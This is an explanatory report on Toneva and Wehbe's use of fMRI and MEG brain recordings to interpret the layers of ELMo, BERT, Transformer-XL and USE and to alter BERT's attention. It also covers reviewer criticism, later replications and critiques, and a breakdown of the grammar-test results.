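# Toneva and Wehbe's use of brain recordings to interpret and improve language models

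## The proposal and how the method works

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text, usually by predicting missing or upcoming words. It processes its input in successive layers, each of which turns a word or passage into a list of numbers called a representation. Researchers call the layers near the input shallow and those near the output deep. The representations must contain useful information about the text, since the models do well at translation, question answering and many other tasks. But no one chooses the numbers by hand, and a person can't easily tell what a list of several hundred decimals represents.

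In *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)...* (2019), Mariya Toneva and Leila Wehbe, both then at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed using recordings of the human brain to work out what language models' representations contain. They gave models the same story that people had read while a scanner recorded their brain activity, then tested which parts of that activity each layer's representation could predict. Where neuroscientists already have some idea of what a brain region does, a successful prediction is a clue to what the layer contains. They tried the method on four models and later altered one of them, BERT, in a way the brain data had suggested. Researchers now use the term brain alignment for how well a model's representations predict brain recordings, which is unrelated to whether the model shares human values.

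### Why use a brain at all

In 2019 the best language systems had no explicit rules of language, which Toneva and Wehbe found perplexing. Engineers trained a network on a large general body of text and then adapted it to a particular task, which gave better results than training on that task alone. The network had apparently learned something general about language, but it was unclear what. Researchers usually investigated this with small tests for a single property, such as whether a representation encodes the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. Toneva and Wehbe thought such tests informative but limited, because high-level meaning is hard to reduce to a test or a measure of behaviour. They argued that the brain is "the only processing system we have that does understand language", and that recordings of it can serve as a proxy for kinds of meaning that no one has managed to define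 in advance.

Toneva and Wehbe also argued that brain recordings could help separate the information in a layer's representation. A representation may mix information about spelling, grammar and plot across all its numbers in no particular order, whereas different brain processes occur in different places and at different moments. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood and can locate these processes to within a few millimetres. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head and can time them to the millisecond, but it locates them only to within centimetres. Predicting the recordings from a representation should therefore split the mixture into parts, each tied to a process at a known place or time. Toneva and Wehbe compared this to a "demultiplexer", a device that separates one combined signal into several outputs.

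The two arguments are somewhat in tension. The brain is attractive because it handles meanings that researchers cannot yet write down. But predicting a brain region's activity from a layer helps to interpret that layer only if researchers know what the region does, so the interpretation can be no more detailed than their knowledge of the region.

The proposal was not entirely new. Wehbe, Vaswani and colleagues (2014), in *Aligning context-based statistical models of language with brain activity during reading*, had predicted MEG recordings from the internal vectors of earlier, smaller networks, and suggested that the brain data might show what those vectors encode. When one network's context vector matched brain activity unexpectedly early, they checked the code and found a bug that made it return a delayed value. Søgaard (2016), in *Evaluating word embeddings with fMRI and eye-tracking*,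 proposed judging word embeddings (fixed lists of numbers, one per word) by how well a regression could predict brain or eye-movement data from them. Jain and Huth (2018), in *Incorporating Context into Language Encoding Models for fMRI*, used the most similar technique. They took a three-layer network, varied how many preceding words it received, and mapped which brain areas each version predicted best to learn how much context each area uses.

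Jain and Huth used a neural network to study the brain. Toneva and Wehbe kept much the same regression but used brain recordings to study the network. Calling this a "reversal" of previous work is accurate for Jain and Huth, but less so for the two earlier papers.

### The four models

All four models were recent and performed well on standard language tasks. ELMo is a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time and updates a running summary as it goes. It does this in both directions through the text. The version used here had two such layers on top of a context-free embedding of each word.

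BERT is a transformer. It uses attention, which sets how much each word's representation draws on each other word, instead of a running summary. It was trained to fill in masked words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. Toneva and Wehbe used the base version, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers per representation.

Transformer-XL adds recurrence to a transformer so that information from earlier text stays available. Its designers wanted it to handle longer contexts than recurrent networks or ordinary transformers could. It had 19 layers, and each representation consisted of 1,024 numbers.

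Unlike the other models, the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) produces a single list of 512 numbers for a whole input, whether a word or a passage. The version in the study averaged over the words and then processed the result. Only its final output was available, so its layers could not be compared.

For each word of the story, Toneva and Wehbe gave a model the most recent $k$ words, ending with that word, and extracted the representation from layer $\ell$. Here $k$ is the context length. BERT can use words on both sides of a position, but in this setup its input ended at the current word, which was also as far as the human reader had read.

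### The recordings

Toneva and Wehbe used existing brain recordings. For *Simultaneously Uncovering the Patterns of Brain Regions Involved in Different Story Reading*, Wehbe, Murphy and colleagues (2014) scanned nine people with fMRI while they read chapter 9 of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and discarded one person's data because of artefacts. The words appeared one at a time in the centre of a screen, for half a second each, over about 45 minutes. All the participants knew the story from the books or films. The MEG recordings, from the other 2014 study, came from three people who read the same 5,176 words at the same pace.

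The scanner produced one fMRI image every 2 seconds, so each image spanned four words. The images were made up of voxels, cubes of tissue 3 mm on each side. Toneva and Wehbe kept between 25,000 and 31,000 voxels of cortex per person. The MEG machine had 306 sensors at 102 places around the head. Averaging its recordings into 25-millisecond bins gave 20 measurements per sensor for every word.

The dataset contains a lot of data from each of very few people. Each participant read the chapter only once, so Toneva and Wehbe could not reduce noise by repeating part of the material and averaging the responses, as many fMRI studies do. This affected how they scored their predictions.

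### From representation to prediction

The core of the method is an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from features of the text. Each fMRI image spans four words, so Toneva and Wehbe first averaged the representations of those words into one list of numbers $x_t$ for image $t$.

Blood responds slowly. The signal peaks about 6 seconds after the event that caused it, so the words on screen during an image have little to do with that image's brightness. The authors therefore predicted each image from the four before it, joined end to end:

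$$z_t = [x_{t-1},\, x_{t-2},\, x_{t-3},\, x_{t-4}]$$

The regression uses the preceding 8 seconds, or 16 words, and finds the best mix of delays for each voxel. Wehbe and colleagues had tried five and six images instead of four in their fMRI study and found no region where the extra ones helped significantly.

A voxel's predicted activity is a weighted sum of the numbers in $z_t$. With BERT there are $4 \times 768 = 3{,}072$ weights to find for every voxel. The whole chapter fills only about 1,300 images, and the authors fitted on three quarters of them at a time, so there are roughly three weights for every observation. Ordinary regression fails in that situation: endless combinations of weights reproduce the fitted data perfectly, noise included, and most of them predict new data badly. Ridge regression deals with this by adding a penalty. For voxel $i$ it chooses the weights

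$$\hat{w}_i = \arg\min_{w} \; \lVert y_i - Zw \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_i \lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

where $y_i$ is the voxel's recorded activity over time and $Z$ stacks the vectors $z_t$, one row per image. The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by $\lambda_i$, so a large weight has to earn its place by reducing the error. With $\lambda_i$ near zero the formula is ordinary regression; with a very large $\lambda_i$ all the weights shrink towards zero and the model predicts almost nothing. The authors set $\lambda_i$ separately for each voxel, by trying out values within the fitting data. In practice noisy voxels end up with heavy penalties and clean ones with light penalties.

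They then predicted the quarter of the chapter they had left out, and repeated this until every quarter had served once as the test. In their tutorial on this family of methods, *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025) describe testing on unseen data as one of its main strengths, since a model with thousands of weights can fit its training data very well and still predict new data poorly. They also caution that a good prediction means only that *some* of the information in the features is present in that part of the brain. It does not show which of BERT's 3,072 inputs contributed to the prediction, or why.

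### The 20-image score

Toneva and Wehbe tested the predictions with a two-way choice. They compared 20 consecutive images from the unseen data with two predicted stretches of the same length, one for the words the person was reading and one from another place chosen at random. The choice was correct if the prediction for the words being read was closer to the recording. They repeated the test many times and used the share of correct choices as the voxel's prediction accuracy. Guessing would give 50%.

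As a made-up example, suppose one voxel's recorded activity over three images, instead of 20, is (0.9, 0.2, −0.5). The prediction for the true passage is (0.5, 0.1, −0.2), and the prediction for the random passage is (−0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The straight-line distance from the recording is about 0.51 for the true passage and 1.4 for the random one, so the choice is correct. The prediction for the true passage missed the first value by nearly half, but it only had to be closer to the recording than the other prediction. If the choice is correct in 70 of 100 draws, the voxel scores 0.70.

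The stretch is 20 images long because single images are so noisy that accuracy on them would be close to chance. Earlier work had found that accuracy levels off after about 15 images, and Toneva and Wehbe used 20 to be safe. To steady the score further, they compared each voxel together with its near neighbours on the cortical surface. For comparison, Wehbe and colleagues had reached 74% on a similar test with 195 hand-made features of the story, though they pooled data from the whole brains of all eight readers.

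With some 30,000 voxels per person, many will score above 50% by chance. Toneva and Wehbe assumed that chance scores are spread symmetrically around 50%, so they used the number of voxels a given distance below 50% to estimate how many were the same distance above it by chance. They raised the score threshold until the estimated share of chance results among the voxels above it was at most 5%. For example, if 1,000 voxels score above 0.6 and 49 score below 0.4, the estimate is $(1+49)/1000$, or 5%, and the 1,000 voxels count as predicted.

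The MEG procedure is simpler because magnetic fields have no lag. It uses one regression per sensor and time point, with no delays, and the choice is between two sets of 20 words.

### What the brain regions are supposed to mean

Knowing which voxels a language model predicts helps interpret the model only if we know what those brain regions do. Neuroscientists had no agreed theory of how the brain processes language, so Toneva and Wehbe labelled the regions using results from an experiment. In *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*, Lerner, Honey and colleagues (2011) played people a recording of a seven-minute story told live on stage. They played it intact, backwards, and with its 608 words, 69 sentences or 11 paragraphs in random order. For each version, they measured where brain activity rose and fell together across listeners. In early auditory cortex it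 did so for every version, even the backward one. Other areas responded consistently only when words or sentences were intact, and some parietal and frontal areas only when whole paragraphs were.

Toneva and Wehbe condensed this into two groups of regions.

| Group | Consistent responses to | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | isolated words and longer passages | inferior frontal gyrus (1a); middle and superior temporal cortex (1b) |
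| 2 | longer passages only | lateral frontal areas; the junction of temporal and parietal cortex; precuneus; two areas on the inner and lower surface of the frontal lobe |

Toneva and Wehbe reason that if a representation predicts activity in group 2, it contains information about long stretches of text. If it predicts activity in group 1, it may contain information about single words, long stretches or both.

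The division is cruder than its source. Lerner and colleagues saw gradual transitions, not sharp borders, and warned that an area's time scale does not determine its function. They also listed the inferior frontal gyrus among the areas involved in understanding whole paragraphs, while Toneva and Wehbe put it in group 1. That discrepancy has limited effect because the 2019 paper's numerical summary uses only 1b and group 2. Chang, Nastase and Hasson (2022) still took the broad idea of a hierarchy as their starting point in *Information flow across the cortical timescale hierarchy during narrative construction*.

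### Reverse inference

Toneva and Wehbe warned their readers about inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region, which Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, called reverse inference. A researcher sees region Z active during a task, recalls that other studies found Z active during process X, and concludes that the task involves X. The conclusion does not follow, because Z may also be active during many other processes.

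Poldrack quantified the problem using Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language. In a database of published experiments, an area there was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language and 199 of 2,353 that did not. Seeing the area active should therefore raise the probability that a task involves language from 0.5 to only 0.69. Smaller regions gave stronger evidence than larger ones.

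Toneva and Wehbe interpreted a match between a layer and a region only if at least one of two conditions held. The first was that the region's function was well studied in a similar task, such as the visual cortex's role in processing letters on a screen. The second was that, within the same experiment, the layer and a specific property of the text predicted the same part of the activity. They tested the second condition with MEG. They scored predictions from ELMo's context-free word embedding alone ($A$), word length alone ($B$), and the two joined together ($A \cup B$), and took $A + B - A \cup B$ as the shared part. The embedding and word length overlapped over the visual cortex from about 100 milliseconds after a word appeared. The same calculation with parts of speech in place of word length showed an overlap at around 200 milliseconds, further forward in the brain. Toneva and Wehbe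 already expected an embedding to contain both properties, so this checked the method against a known answer.

Their fMRI interpretations depend on the first condition, where the safeguard is weaker. Toneva and Wehbe treat group 2's role in long-range context as well enough established, but its regions are large, and Poldrack's figures suggest that activity in large regions is poor evidence for any one process. Participants in the original work also listened to a story, whereas these participants read one word at a time. If a representation predicts activity in group 2, that is decent evidence that it has something to do with long passages, but much weaker evidence about what that something is.

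Toneva and Wehbe also ruled out ranking models by their scores. Two networks may organise the same information differently, and it may be easier to extract from one than from the other with a linear regression. A higher score for BERT than for ELMo would therefore not show that BERT captures more of what the brain does. So they held the network fixed and changed one thing at a time: the context length, the layer depth, or the type of attention.

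## What the recordings showed about layers and context

In the MEG test, ELMo's word embedding shared predictive power with word length from about 100 milliseconds and with part of speech from about 200 milliseconds, as Toneva and Wehbe had expected. They measured this overlap as $A + B - (A \cup B)$, where $A$ and $B$ are the accuracies of the two predictors used separately and $A \cup B$ is their accuracy when used together. In a made-up example, if the embedding scores 60%, word length 58% and the pair 61%, the shared part is 57%. Guessing would give 50%, so the two overlap a good deal. If the pair scored 68% instead, the shared part would be 50%, meaning no overlap.

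This was a fair but easy test of the method. Researchers can check whether an embedding contains word length without brain recordings, by fitting a regression from the embedding to word length. The overlap also doesn't show that length is the cause. Long words tend to be rare, for instance, and anything correlated with length could produce the same result.

### One word against ten

Toneva and Wehbe used fMRI to test whether the models combine words into something more than a list. For each model, they compared the embedding of the latest word with a representation of the latest ten words. The ten-word representation came from a middle layer (layer 1 in ELMo, 7 in BERT, 11 in Transformer-XL) or, for USE, from its only output. Ten words is about the length of a sentence in the story that Lerner and colleagues had used to sort the brain regions.

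The single-word embeddings of all four models predicted activity in the temporal regions of group 1, which respond to isolated words as well as longer passages. The ten-word representations from ELMo, BERT and Transformer-XL predicted activity in parts of those regions and in parts of group 2, which responds only to longer passages. The embeddings predicted almost nothing that the ten-word representations missed. Toneva and Wehbe concluded that these representations probably contain information about both the recent context and the latest word, which makes sense for models that learned partly by predicting a word at a given position.

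Unlike the other models' outputs, USE's ten-word output did poorly in group 1, and it predicted a much smaller part of group 2 than they did. Toneva and Wehbe suggested that this might be because USE averages its words, which may be a crude way of combining them, and because it represents whole sentences and so does not have to keep the latest word separate. They inferred that its output holds only long-range information. That inference goes a little far, since a linear regression can also fail when the information is present in a form it cannot use.

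The comparison between one and ten words of context also has a confound. To allow for the slow blood response, the regression always received the text shown during the four preceding images, so even the single-word version used 16 words, as four separate averages. The ten-word version added the model's own way of combining words, plus up to nine earlier words. An advantage for the ten-word version in group 2 is evidence that the combining matters, but some of the gain could come from the earlier words.

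### Depth and context length

The next experiment varied both the layer and the number of words given to the model, up to 40 words (20 seconds of reading). In ELMo, BERT and Transformer-XL, the middle layers predicted the recordings best once the context was longer than 15 words. The deepest layers' predictions improved sharply as the context grew towards ten words, then got worse.

Transformer-XL was the only model whose predictions of brain activity kept improving with longer context. Toneva and Wehbe took this as a sign that its designers had succeeded in making it retain more distant text. Elsewhere in the paper they claim only that its performance does not degrade, which is the safer reading. The longest context tested was 40 words, shorter than the average paragraph (about 55 words) in the story Lerner and colleagues used, so the experiment provides little evidence about memory for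 a plot.

BERT's first layer behaved unlike the first layers of the other two models. When Toneva and Wehbe subtracted its score from the scores of BERT's later layers, the resulting curves looked much more like Transformer-XL's. They suggested that layer 1 combines the word embeddings in a way that discards longer context, and then altered BERT's attention. But the difference between a later layer and layer 1 can grow even when the later layer's score falls. If layer 1 fell from 60% to 55% as context grew and layer 7 fell from 64% to 62%, the difference would rise from 4 points to 7. The adjusted curves show that the later layers' scores improve relative to layer 1's as context grows, but not that they rise in absolute terms, as Transformer-XL's do.

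A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, raised another possible artefact. Toneva and Wehbe had cut the text into windows of fixed length, while many of these models were trained on whole sentences. A four-word window will often begin in the middle of a clause. Some of the deep layers' early improvement may therefore come from input that is more like their training text, and have little to do with how much context the brain uses.

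### Does a prediction explain anything?

The area chair oversaw the reviews and recommended accepting Toneva and Wehbe's paper, but doubted that it had shown what the networks' representations correspond to. The chair wrote that finding correlations is "very different from helping to explain something". An explanation would need a theory of how the model does what it does, followed by a test of that theory. Even a complete list of what each pattern of activity stands for might not explain causally how the network produces its output.

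Reviewer 3 was harsher, saying that the paper gave no insight into the pretrained models and that its promise of interpretation was misleading. The reviewer noted that Toneva and Wehbe never tested their central idea, that brain recordings would split a representation into more interpretable parts. They also hadn't compared the models with a simple baseline, such as predicting brain activity from earlier brain activity alone.

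Toneva and Wehbe tested predictions on unseen data, used independent evidence of what a brain region does, and changed one thing at a time. These safeguards help guard against chance results, careless reading of brain maps and unfair comparisons between models. They don't answer the area chair's objection, because a prediction can meet all three and still leave unclear which property of the text produced it. The missing baseline matters for the same reason.

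The layer results are the best answer to Reviewer 3 because they gave specific, checkable claims about the models. At least one of those claims, the advantage of middle layers, has held up well. It shows where in a network the brain-relevant information is easiest to extract, but not what that information is.

### A second run on the same data

Lamprou, Pollick and Moshfeghi (2025), in *Aligning Brain Activity with Advanced Transformer Models*, used their own code to repeat the BERT experiment on the same eight readers' fMRI data. The curves had the same overall shape as the originals, with accuracy peaking at ten words of context and then declining, but the exact values differed. Lamprou and colleagues attributed this to an incomplete description of how the 2019 scores were averaged, different hardware, and an unreported random seed in a compression step.

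Lamprou and colleagues reduced every representation to ten numbers before the regression, using principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the representations vary most. Toneva and Wehbe don't mention this step in their 2019 paper, but Lamprou and colleagues' complaint about the missing seed suggests that the original analysis included it. If so, each voxel's regression had 40 inputs instead of the 3,072 that BERT's full representations would give. The layer curves would then show how well each layer's ten most variable directions predict brain activity, which may differ from how well the whole layer does.

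They also tried four relatives of BERT:

| Model | How it differs from BERT | Result against BERT |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | retuned training choices | slightly better in almost every layer at its peak |
| DistilBERT | 40% smaller | slightly better in every layer |
| ALBERT | all layers share the same weights | no major difference |
| ELECTRA | learns to spot replaced words | no better |

Accuracy fell with longer context in all the models. The differences between models are small, and Lamprou and colleagues read them as signs of which training choices make a model more brain-like, the kind of ranking that Toneva and Wehbe had ruled out. Their change to BERT is more useful. Making it ignore punctuation and other symbols raised accuracy by up to about 1.5%, only in layers 7 to 12, and reduced the drop in accuracy at longer contexts. Part of that drop may therefore come from how BERT handles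 symbols.

This replication increases confidence in the code and the general pattern, but it can't show that the pattern holds for other readers or another story.

### Simple features that predict the brain

The missing baselines mattered a great deal in other work. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three datasets that others had used to argue that language models resemble the brain. They focused on one in which people read short passages and the scanner took one image per sentence. Their main model was GPT2-XL, a 48-layer transformer.

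Some earlier studies of these data had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so neighbouring sentences from one passage could end up in both. Brain activity drifts slowly, so each brain image resembles the ones before and after it whatever the person is reading. Feghhi and colleagues therefore built a baseline that contained only information about which images were close together in time, and nothing about language. With shuffled splits, it beat GPT2-XL in both of the dataset's experiments and accounted for 81.5% and 62.7% of what GPT2-XL explained. When they tested properly, by holding out whole passages, the ranking of the layers nearly reversed, with the middle layers performing best instead of the early and late ones.

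They used only whole passages for the rest of the analysis and added simple features one at a time. This table gives the share of the brain activity explained by GPT2-XL that the features also explained.

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage, untrained GPT2-XL | 98.4% | 100% |
| The same two features, trained GPT2-XL | 39.1% | 60.7% |
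| Plus fixed word embeddings, trained GPT2-XL | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus word senses and sentence structure, trained GPT2-XL | 89.9% | 97.8% |

On these data, most of a trained model's success at predicting brain recordings required almost no understanding of words in context. Feghhi and colleagues caution that the gap between simple and complex features might be much larger in datasets with more recordings per person.

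How much of this applies to the 2019 study depends first on how Toneva and Wehbe divided their data. They used four-fold cross-validation but did not describe the folds. Lamprou and colleagues, who report following the same procedure, held out one of the four scanner runs each time. The scoring also suggests contiguous folds, because it used stretches of 20 consecutive images from the unseen data, and randomly shuffling the images would leave almost no such stretches. The folds were very probably contiguous, so the objection to shuffling does not apply. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues note in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026), a later study of the same three datasets, that most work in the field uses contiguous splits.

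Sentence length can't have helped in quite the same way either. The Harry Potter readers saw words at a fixed rate, four per fMRI image, and the models received fixed-length windows of text that didn't indicate their position in the chapter. The broader criticism still stands, because Toneva and Wehbe did not check how much of their fMRI scores word length, or a word's position in its sentence, could explain. Comparing layers of the same network doesn't remove the problem, since these properties may be easier to extract from one layer than from another.

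Toneva and Wehbe's claim that context matters has stronger support. Hadidi and colleagues found that, with contiguous splits, models that use context predicted brain activity better than fixed word embeddings did on all three datasets.

### Why the middle layers?

In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies and credited Toneva and Wehbe with first demonstrating the advantage of middle layers, which later work had repeatedly confirmed. The exact depth varies by model family, with OPT models doing best about three quarters of the way through and LLaMA models peaking relatively early.

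The fact that brains and language models both predict the next word does not easily explain why they match, because a model's predictions are best at its last layer and its match to the brain is best in earlier ones. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, measured this in six language models. They used fMRI from three people, who had each listened to about 20 hours of stories, and recordings from electrodes on the brains of nine others. Prediction error fell steadily up to the last layer, but the layers that best matched the brain lay between 40% and 70% of the way through.

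Cheng and colleagues proposed intrinsic dimension instead, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate any point on the surface that a layer's representations occupy. This may be far smaller than the number of values in the layer, just as two coordinates can locate any point on a crumpled sheet of paper in three-dimensional space. They take a higher intrinsic dimension as a sign of richer, more abstract features. Across the layers of the six models, intrinsic dimension had a rank correlation of 0.88 with fMRI prediction and 0.83 with prediction of the electrode recordings. The correlations for next-word error were −0.63 and −0.31, where −1 would mean that better word prediction always went with better brain prediction.

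The explanation is not settled. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) used Chinese, English and French, and found that neither next-word error nor intrinsic dimension followed the pattern of brain scores across layers. The two studies agree only in rejecting next-word prediction as the main cause.

The direction of inference has also changed since 2019, when Toneva and Wehbe used brain recordings to interpret language models. Cheng and colleagues instead tried to explain the brain scores by studying the models. To find out what the middle layers contain, they measured the models' geometry and ran tests for single linguistic properties, the sort that Toneva and Wehbe had found too limited.

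### Which features do the predicting

A layer can predict brain activity well even if most of its contents don't contribute to the prediction. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, searched for the few directions in a representation that best predict brain activity, discarded the rest and fitted the regression again. Across three datasets of people listening to speech, 1–3% of the original dimensions were enough to recover the full prediction. PCA usually needed hundreds of dimensions to do as well, because the directions that vary most in a model are not the ones that best predict brain activity. This is a reason to be wary of the 2019 layer curves if they were in fact computed from ten principal components.

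The useful directions carried more information about a word's position in its sentence than the same number of PCA directions did. Some also carried information about the loudness of the speech, although the models had received only a transcript. Paris and Finn think these directions probably hold linguistic features that happen to vary with loudness. A researcher who saw only the brain map could easily conclude that the model represents sound.

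Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, tried to name the features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that turns a model's dense representation into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often label such a feature by looking at the text that activates it most. The brain recordings came from eight people who had listened to 200 sentences, three times each, in a high-field scanner. Small sets of features predicted responses in the language regions about as well as the model's full representation of 2,304 numbers, and the most general features accounted for most of this predictive power. One of the two most common features responded to places and scenes. The other tracked how many tokens, or word pieces, the model had split the sentence into, which is mostly a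 sign of rare words.

In 2019, Toneva and Wehbe placed the middle frontal gyrus and an area near the left junction of temporal and parietal cortex in group 2, and took successful predictions there as evidence of long-range context. Lepori and colleagues found that in the middle frontal gyrus, the model's features added no significant improvement over surprisal, a single number for how unexpected the words were. Near the left temporal-parietal junction, they found voxels that respond to content about people. A representation could therefore also succeed in these areas because it tracks difficult words or mentions of people.

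Toneva (2026) describes a similar problem in her own group's work in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*. She reports that models trained only on written text can predict activity in parts of the auditory cortex that process basic features of speech. Words with more letters usually have more sounds, so a regression can link the model's information about letters to the auditory cortex's response to sounds. In 2019, Toneva and Wehbe had used an overlap through word length as proof that their method worked.

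This time, besides measuring an overlap, the researchers located the model's information about word length and disrupted it, and the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. This is much closer to what the area chair had asked for, a specific idea about the cause and an experiment to test it. Toneva adds that they caught the problem only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well, and that in less familiar parts of the brain such hidden correlations "can easily lead us astray".

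## Changing BERT's attention and testing its grammar

Toneva and Wehbe had already intervened in a model in 2019, using a less precise method. They removed the learned attention from one layer of BERT at a time. They expected the layer to predict brain activity less well, but in the first half of the network the predictions improved. They then tested BERT on English grammar and reported that the same change helped. The word "improving" in their title refers to this result.

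### Switching off learned attention

Each layer of BERT receives one representation per word from the layer below, and attention mixes these together. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the representations, the layer multiplies $X$ by three learned matrices to get queries $Q = XW^Q$, keys $K = XW^K$ and values $V = XW^V$. It then computes

$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

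The product $QK^\top$ contains a score for every pair of words, which is high when one word's query resembles the other's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query, keeps the scores from growing with that number. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, so each word gets positive weights that add up to 1. The word's output is the weighted average of all the words' values. Each layer of BERT has 12 attention heads, which do this in parallel with separate matrices.

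Toneva and Wehbe replaced the query and key matrices with zeros and the value matrix with the identity, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. They kept the rest of BERT as it was and did not retrain the model.

As a made-up example, suppose the three words in "farmers often smile" have the representations (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 6). With learned matrices, the scores for "smile" might be 2, 0 and 1. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$, $e^0 = 1$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, the weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the output for "smile" depends mostly on its subject, "farmers". With zeros in the query and key matrices, all three scores are 0, so every weight is one third and the output is the plain average, (2, 3).

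All three words receive the same attention output, (2, 3). They remain distinct because BERT adds this output to each word's own representation. But in this layer a verb no longer draws more on its subject than on any other word. The name "uniform attention" describes only part of the change, which also removes the value matrix, a learned transformation of each word.

### The effect on brain prediction

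For contexts of up to 25 words, uniform attention improved the 20-image scores of layers 1 to 6. It worsened the scores of the deep layers except the last, with the largest decline in layer 11.

The learned attention in shallow layers may discard information about earlier words that the brain keeps. Another possible explanation is that the fMRI signal changes slowly. With uniform attention, layer 1 works mostly from each word's embedding and a running average of the embeddings around it. That average changes little from one word to the next, so it might help predict a slow signal whatever the brain does with context. Toneva and Wehbe could have tested this by predicting the recordings from a plain average of the same embeddings, but they don't report doing so.

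The result doesn't mean that learned attention is irrelevant to the brain. Lamarre, Chen and Deniz (2022), in *Attention weights accurately predict language representations in the brain*, found that the attention weights themselves predicted brain activity well.

Toneva and Wehbe also measured the improvement only in the output of the layer they altered. They don't report whether the layers above it, which received the altered output, predicted brain activity any better. The grammar tests, by contrast, depend on the network's final output.

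### How the grammar tests work

Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, generated about 350,000 pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. They wanted a separate test of grammar because most sentences are simple, so a model can predict words well on average and still fail on difficult constructions. One pair consists of "The farmer near the parents smiles" and the same sentence ending in "smile". The verb has to agree with "farmer", although "parents" is closer. In other pairs, a whole clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "The farmer that the parents love swims".

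In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) adapted these tests to BERT, which uses the words on both sides of a gap. Goldberg masked the verb and compared BERT's scores for its two forms. In "the game that the guard hates [MASK] bad", BERT passes if "is" scores higher than "are". Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Goldberg had expected a network built only on attention to fail, and was surprised by how well it did. When an object relative clause (such as "that the parents love") came between the subject and the verb, BERT chose the correct verb form 89% of the time. Marvin and Linzen had recorded 50% for a recurrent network and 85% for people, though the procedures differed too much to compare the scores strictly.

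Toneva and Wehbe used the 13 tests that Goldberg kept, partly because these tests require no further training, which might hide the effect of the alteration. Toneva and Wehbe describe all 13 as tests of subject-verb agreement, but three test reflexive pronouns, such as the choice between "himself" and "themselves" in "The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed himself".

### Eight wins, three models

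Toneva and Wehbe reported that the altered models did significantly better than the original BERT on 8 of the 13 tests and matched it on 4 of the other 5. They used layer 11 as the control because uniform attention there had worsened brain prediction the most. BERT with that layer altered did no better than the original on 12 of the 13 tests.

The full scores, shown as percentages, are less favourable. Each numbered column is a separate model with uniform attention in that layer only, and bold marks the eight significant wins. Toneva and Wehbe give no averages, so those in the last two rows were calculated for this report from their rounded scores. The first row of averages weights every test equally, and the second weights each test by its number of sentence pairs.

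| Test | Original | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| In a clause after a verb such as "knew" | 83 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 84 | 83 | 83 |
| Two verbs joined by "and", close together | 89 | 88 | 90 | 91 | 88 | 88 | 91 | 88 |
| Two verbs joined by "and", far apart | 98 | 96 | 97 | 95 | 95 | 96 | **100** | 96 |
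| Across a prepositional phrase | 85 | 86 | **93** | 88 | 86 | 80 | 88 | 82 |
| Across a subject relative clause | 84 | 83 | 83 | 84 | 84 | 83 | **85** | 83 |
| Across an object relative clause | 89 | 87 | 91 | 90 | 86 | 83 | **92** | 86 |
| Across an object relative clause, no "that" | 86 | 87 | 80 | 75 | 72 | 75 | 87 | 84 |
| In an object relative clause | 95 | **97** | 95 | 96 | 92 | 91 | 91 | 93 |
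| In an object relative clause, no "that" | 79 | **83** | 72 | 70 | 69 | 74 | 74 | 72 |
| Reflexive, simple | 94 | 91 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 | **99** | 95 |
| Reflexive, in a clause after a verb such as "thought" | 89 | 88 | 85 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| Reflexive, across a relative clause | 80 | 79 | **84** | 82 | 68 | 66 | 79 | 76 |
| Mean (own calculation) | 88.5 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 87.5 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 88.8 | 86.2 |
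| Weighted mean (own calculation) | 85.5 | 85.9 | 85.7 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 78.5 | 85.3 | 82.3 |

Of the eight wins, two came from the model altered at layer 1, two from the model altered at layer 2 and four from the model altered at layer 6. Taking the best of three models for each test makes the alteration look better than it is. If altering a layer moved each score up or down at random, with even odds, the chance that at least one of the three models beats the original on a given test would be seven in eight.

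There is also no reason to think that one model could have all eight gains at once. For agreement inside an object relative clause without "that", altering layer 1 raised accuracy from 79% to 83%, but altering layer 6 cut it to 74% and altering layer 2 cut it to 72%, a loss as large as the control's. The paper marks a result as significant only when it is the best score on its test, so it does not mark losses like these.

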